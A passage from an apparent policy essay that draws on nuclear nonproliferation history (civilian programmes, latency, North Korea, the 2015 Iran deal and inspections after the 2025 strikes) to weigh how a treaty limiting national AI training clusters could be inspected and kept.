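National clusters tend to lose this advantage. To justify the expense, a government will want its cluster to serve ministries, universities, companies and perhaps the armed forces as well as train models. These uses make the cluster more useful, and so raise the value of membership, but they also make thorough inspection harder for the government to accept. Exempting a small, separate cluster from inspection for the most sensitive work would ease this conflict.

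### Do civilian programmes lead to weapons?

The nuclear record allows a rough test of whether peaceful capability makes states more likely to break out. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help with civilian nuclear technology were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Fuhrmann found this link even for help that many consider harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors.

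Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, looked instead at countries that were building or running nuclear power reactors. The data cover each country in each year from 1954 to 2000. The yearly chance of starting a weapons programme depends on which reactors count:

| Country's reactors that year | Country-years | Chance of starting a weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
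| None operating | 5,606 | 0.25% |
| At least one operating | 592 | 0.17% |
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% |
| At least one operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% |

The percentages for countries with reactors represent one case in the second row and four in the last. Miller therefore ran nine statistical models, most of which accounted for differences such as industrial capacity, rivalries and alliances. Energy programmes were associated with a lower chance of seeking weapons in seven models, but the effect was not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level in any of the nine. Miller acknowledges that, with so few cases, a moderate effect in either direction could have gone undetected.

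The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Fuhrmann's result is therefore about the spread of knowledge and equipment in general, while Miller's is about large, visible programmes that depend on foreign suppliers.

Miller suggests that such programmes might hold a state back because they attract attention and make sanctions more likely. In 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries seeking weapons, analysts underestimated progress 15 per cent of the time if the country had an energy programme and 52 per cent if it did not. The United States imposed sanctions in 29 per cent of the years in which a country with an energy programme was seeking weapons, compared with 9 per cent for countries without one.

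An energy programme also gives a state more to lose. When Taiwanese officials discussed American demands over their nuclear work in 1977, most favoured accepting them, because nuclear power would soon provide half of Taiwan's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced a similar threat, and both gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s. In the durability condition, the energy programme raised both d and what the state would lose if caught. A national cluster that depends on imported chips could do the same, but less strongly, because chips keep working without fresh supplies, while a reactor needs new fuel every year or two.

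More scrutiny did not make American analysts more accurate overall. They overestimated progress in 48 per cent of their assessments of countries with energy programmes, compared with 15 per cent of those of countries without them. Close attention to a visible programme can therefore raise f, the chance that a state is punished for something it has not done.

The restraints have also failed. France, India, Pakistan and South Africa all acquired nuclear weapons while they had energy programmes. The United States waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan when other aims seemed more important. In all, four of the nine countries that sought weapons with an energy programme got them, as did three of the eight that sought them without one.

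### States that could build a bomb but have not

Power reactors are only a loose parallel for training clusters, since a reactor can't supply material for a bomb without a reprocessing plant. Nuclear latency, in which a state can enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel but has no nuclear weapons, is a closer parallel. Miller cites data showing that 21 countries have developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring nuclear weapons.

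Latency could itself be a reason to stay in an agreement. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* describes three ways it might deter an attack: the state could respond by building weapons, it could retaliate once it had them, or the attacker might not be sure that the state had no weapons already. If any of these worked, a state would get some of the benefits of a bomb without breaking its promise.

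Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, found little sign of such protection. According to Malandra's slides on the study, Mehta and Whitlark identified 22 states with working plants larger than laboratory scale between 1945 and 2012. They compared these with other states on outcomes including deadly military disputes, American aid and American sanctions, and accounted for factors such as alliances, rivalries and wealth.

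Latent states were no less likely to be the target of a military dispute, and they were more likely to start one and to face American sanctions. Mehta and Whitlark write that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". An earlier analysis, based on a list of 241 enrichment and reprocessing plants, found preliminary evidence that latent states were attacked less often. The result therefore depends on how researchers measure latency and conflict.

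For AI, the equivalent would be a state that owned a cluster large enough to break the limit but had not done so. If Mehta and Whitlark are right, its neighbours would be more likely to treat it with more suspicion than with more respect, and the cluster would be worth less than its government expected. But the cluster might still be worth having, because it has economic uses that an enrichment plant lacks.

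### Why selection distorts the record

These studies are all observational, because researchers can't assign reactors or enrichment plants at random. Some governments seek civilian technology because they want a bomb, which makes the technology look more dangerous than it is. Suppliers also refuse some of the states they distrust, which has the opposite effect.

Imagine 100 states, of which 20 are ambitious, with a 30 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme, and 80 are content, with a 2 per cent chance. Reactors have no effect on either group. In each case below, 40 states get reactors:

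| Who gets reactors | Weapons programmes among states with reactors | Among states without |
|---|---|---|
| 15 ambitious and 25 content states | 12.5% | 4.3% |
| 2 ambitious and 38 content states | 3.4% | 10.4% |

A researcher who could not observe ambition would wrongly conclude that reactors tripled the danger in the first case and cut it by two-thirds in the second.

Researchers can reduce this problem. Miller measured energy programmes a year before any weapons programme began, so the weapons programme was less likely to have caused the energy programme. Miller found only one country, Libya, that other states had prevented from getting a power reactor, and Libya was already seeking weapons. But no dataset measures a government's private intentions, and states that expect to cheat may avoid civilian programmes because those programmes attract attention.

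A compute regime would produce the same distortion from the start, because its sponsors would approve clusters for the states they trusted most, and those states would probably behave well. Like Japan's long record, ten years without a violation would then be weak evidence that a less trusted state would behave well under the same inspections.

### North Korea

From the start, NPT membership offered North Korea little that it valued as much as a bomb. North Korea joined in December 1985, the same month the Soviet Union agreed to help it build a power reactor, but construction of that reactor never began. North Korea was already building another reactor suited to making plutonium.

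North Korea did not let its safeguards agreement with the IAEA take effect until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion, but the agency's samples indicated that it had done so several times. By then, according to Miller, it had probably produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs. Inspectors detected the violation too late to prevent it.

In early 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two waste sites that could have settled the matter. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it was leaving the NPT. Article X of the treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before the notice period ended.

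The next year, North Korea signed the Agreed Framework with the United States. North Korea froze its plutonium programme under IAEA monitoring. In return, an international group would build it two power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons, and it would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until they were ready. The freeze lasted eight years, which suggests that a state with a strong motive to build weapons may still accept limits in exchange for aid.

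Neither side fully kept its promises. The reactors were due around 2003, but major construction began only in 2002. North Korea had been secretly acquiring equipment to enrich uranium. After American officials confronted it in October 2002, the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and restarted its reactor. On 10 January 2003 it withdrew from the NPT with one day's notice, arguing that it had already served the rest of the notice period in 1993. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

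When North Korea was caught in 1992, the consequence was a negotiation. If being caught carries no penalty, the d required in the illustration above is 0.73 instead of 0.44. North Korea also kept everything it had built as a member. An AI agreement could require a state that withdraws to return its chips, as the US agreement with Japan does for nuclear equipment. But a government ready to expel inspectors would probably keep the chips too, so a longer notice period with inspectors still on site might be more useful than a right to get them back.

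### The 2015 Iran deal

Iran is the more relevant case for national clusters because its agreement allowed it to keep enriching uranium under inspection. It had given others good reason for distrust. Its enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow became public only in 2002 and 2009, after outsiders had discovered them. In July 2015 it reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU. In return for relief from sanctions, it accepted these main limits:

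| Subject | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges used for enrichment | 5,060 of its oldest model | 10 years |
| Level of enrichment | 3.67 per cent | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg, in the form of gas | 15 years |
| Underground plant at Fordow | No enrichment | 15 years |
| Centrifuge production | Continuous monitoring | 20 years |
| Supply of uranium ore concentrate | Continuous monitoring | 25 years |

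The negotiators chose the limits so that Iran would need at least a year to produce enough uranium for one bomb. Before the deal, it would have needed two or three months. This breakout time is the enrichment work required divided by the plant's capacity, and the same calculation applies to a training cluster.

Enrichment work is measured in separative work units. Producing enough uranium for a bomb, about 28 kg enriched to 90 per cent, takes roughly 5,400 units if the state starts with natural uranium. If each centrifuge provides 0.9 units a year, 5,060 of them provide about 4,550 a year, so the enrichment would take 14 months. Starting with the permitted stock shortens this to about 12 months. The cap on the stock mattered because a state that starts with partly enriched uranium has less work left to do. A compute regime has the same problem with permitted models just under the threshold.

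The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits, but President Trump withdrew the United States on 8 May 2018 and restored sanctions. He argued that the deal was too weak, failed to cover Iran's missiles and regional wars, and would expire. The expiry was a serious concern, as President Obama had acknowledged in 2015 that breakout time could shrink almost to zero once the main limits ended. But those limits still had years to run when the United States left.

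Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day to under half a million within little more than a year. Most of what made membership valuable had gone. Iran still kept to the main limits for almost 14 months, while European governments tried to preserve some trade. It then exceeded the limits in steps, and announced most of them:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Iran exceeds the limits on its stock and on the level of enrichment |
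| February 2021 | It stops applying the Additional Protocol |
| April 2021 | It begins enriching to 60 per cent |
| July 2024 | The US secretary of state puts breakout time at one or two weeks |
| 12 June 2025 | The IAEA's board finds Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations |
| 13 June 2025 | Israel attacks, and the United States bombs three nuclear sites nine days later |
| September 2025 | UN sanctions return |

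These steps were a middle course between complying with the deal and rushing to build a bomb. Each one put more pressure on other governments to restore the deal's benefits, and Iran could reverse most of the steps if they did. The steps also brought Iran closer to a weapon. The IAEA estimated that, just before the attack, Iran had about 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs with a little further work.

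Inspections under the Iran nuclear deal had worked as the negotiators intended. Inspectors had a high chance of catching a breakout at a declared plant, and nobody showed that Iran had attempted one while the deal was intact. The deal failed because an election changed the United States' view of it and nothing in the text deterred the United States from leaving. Any participant could bring back UN sanctions if it believed Iran was in serious breach, but if one of the deal's sponsors left, Iran's only remedy was to stop complying itself.

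### Inspections after the strikes

The Pentagon estimated in July 2025 that the bombing had set Iran's nuclear programme back by up to two years. The bombing also led to the loss of the world's best source of information about the programme, which was inspection. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that the IAEA has had no access to Iran's key nuclear facilities since June 2025, and that another war, which began on 28 February 2026, damaged nuclear sites again. Without access, inspectors can't confirm how much of the highly enriched uranium survived or where it is.

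In November 2026 the IAEA called access "critical" and urged Iran to take small steps towards restoring it. Iran replied that talks on inspection could not resume while President Trump was publicly threatening to attack its nuclear facilities, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. Iran has not renounced inspection in principle. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that it promised to resume its safeguards obligations in full once legal and practical conditions allowed.

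The two sides disagree about who broke the bargain. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, replied that they were blaming the victim instead of the aggressor, according to Iran's state broadcaster (Press TV, 2026, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*). Iran had restricted inspectors for years, but they did not lose all access to the bombed sites until the strikes.

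Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts this kind of refusal. Iran fears that inspectors' reports on the surviving uranium could help its enemies choose their next targets. The attackers could find Natanz and Fordow without inspectors because both locations had been public for years, but the location of any material Iran has since moved would be far more useful to them. As Iran's fear of another attack grows, it can safely reveal less, and its secrecy makes the case for an attack appear stronger to its opponents.

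Governments could face the same problem if they suspected that a national AI cluster was being used for a forbidden run. If they bombed it while inspectors still had access, every other state with a declared cluster would have to consider whether declaring it had made it a target. To address a similar fear, India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they exchange lists of those facilities every January. A compute regime could include the same promise for any cluster that remained open to inspection. A state that expelled the inspectors would lose this protection, so it would have one more reason to let them stay.
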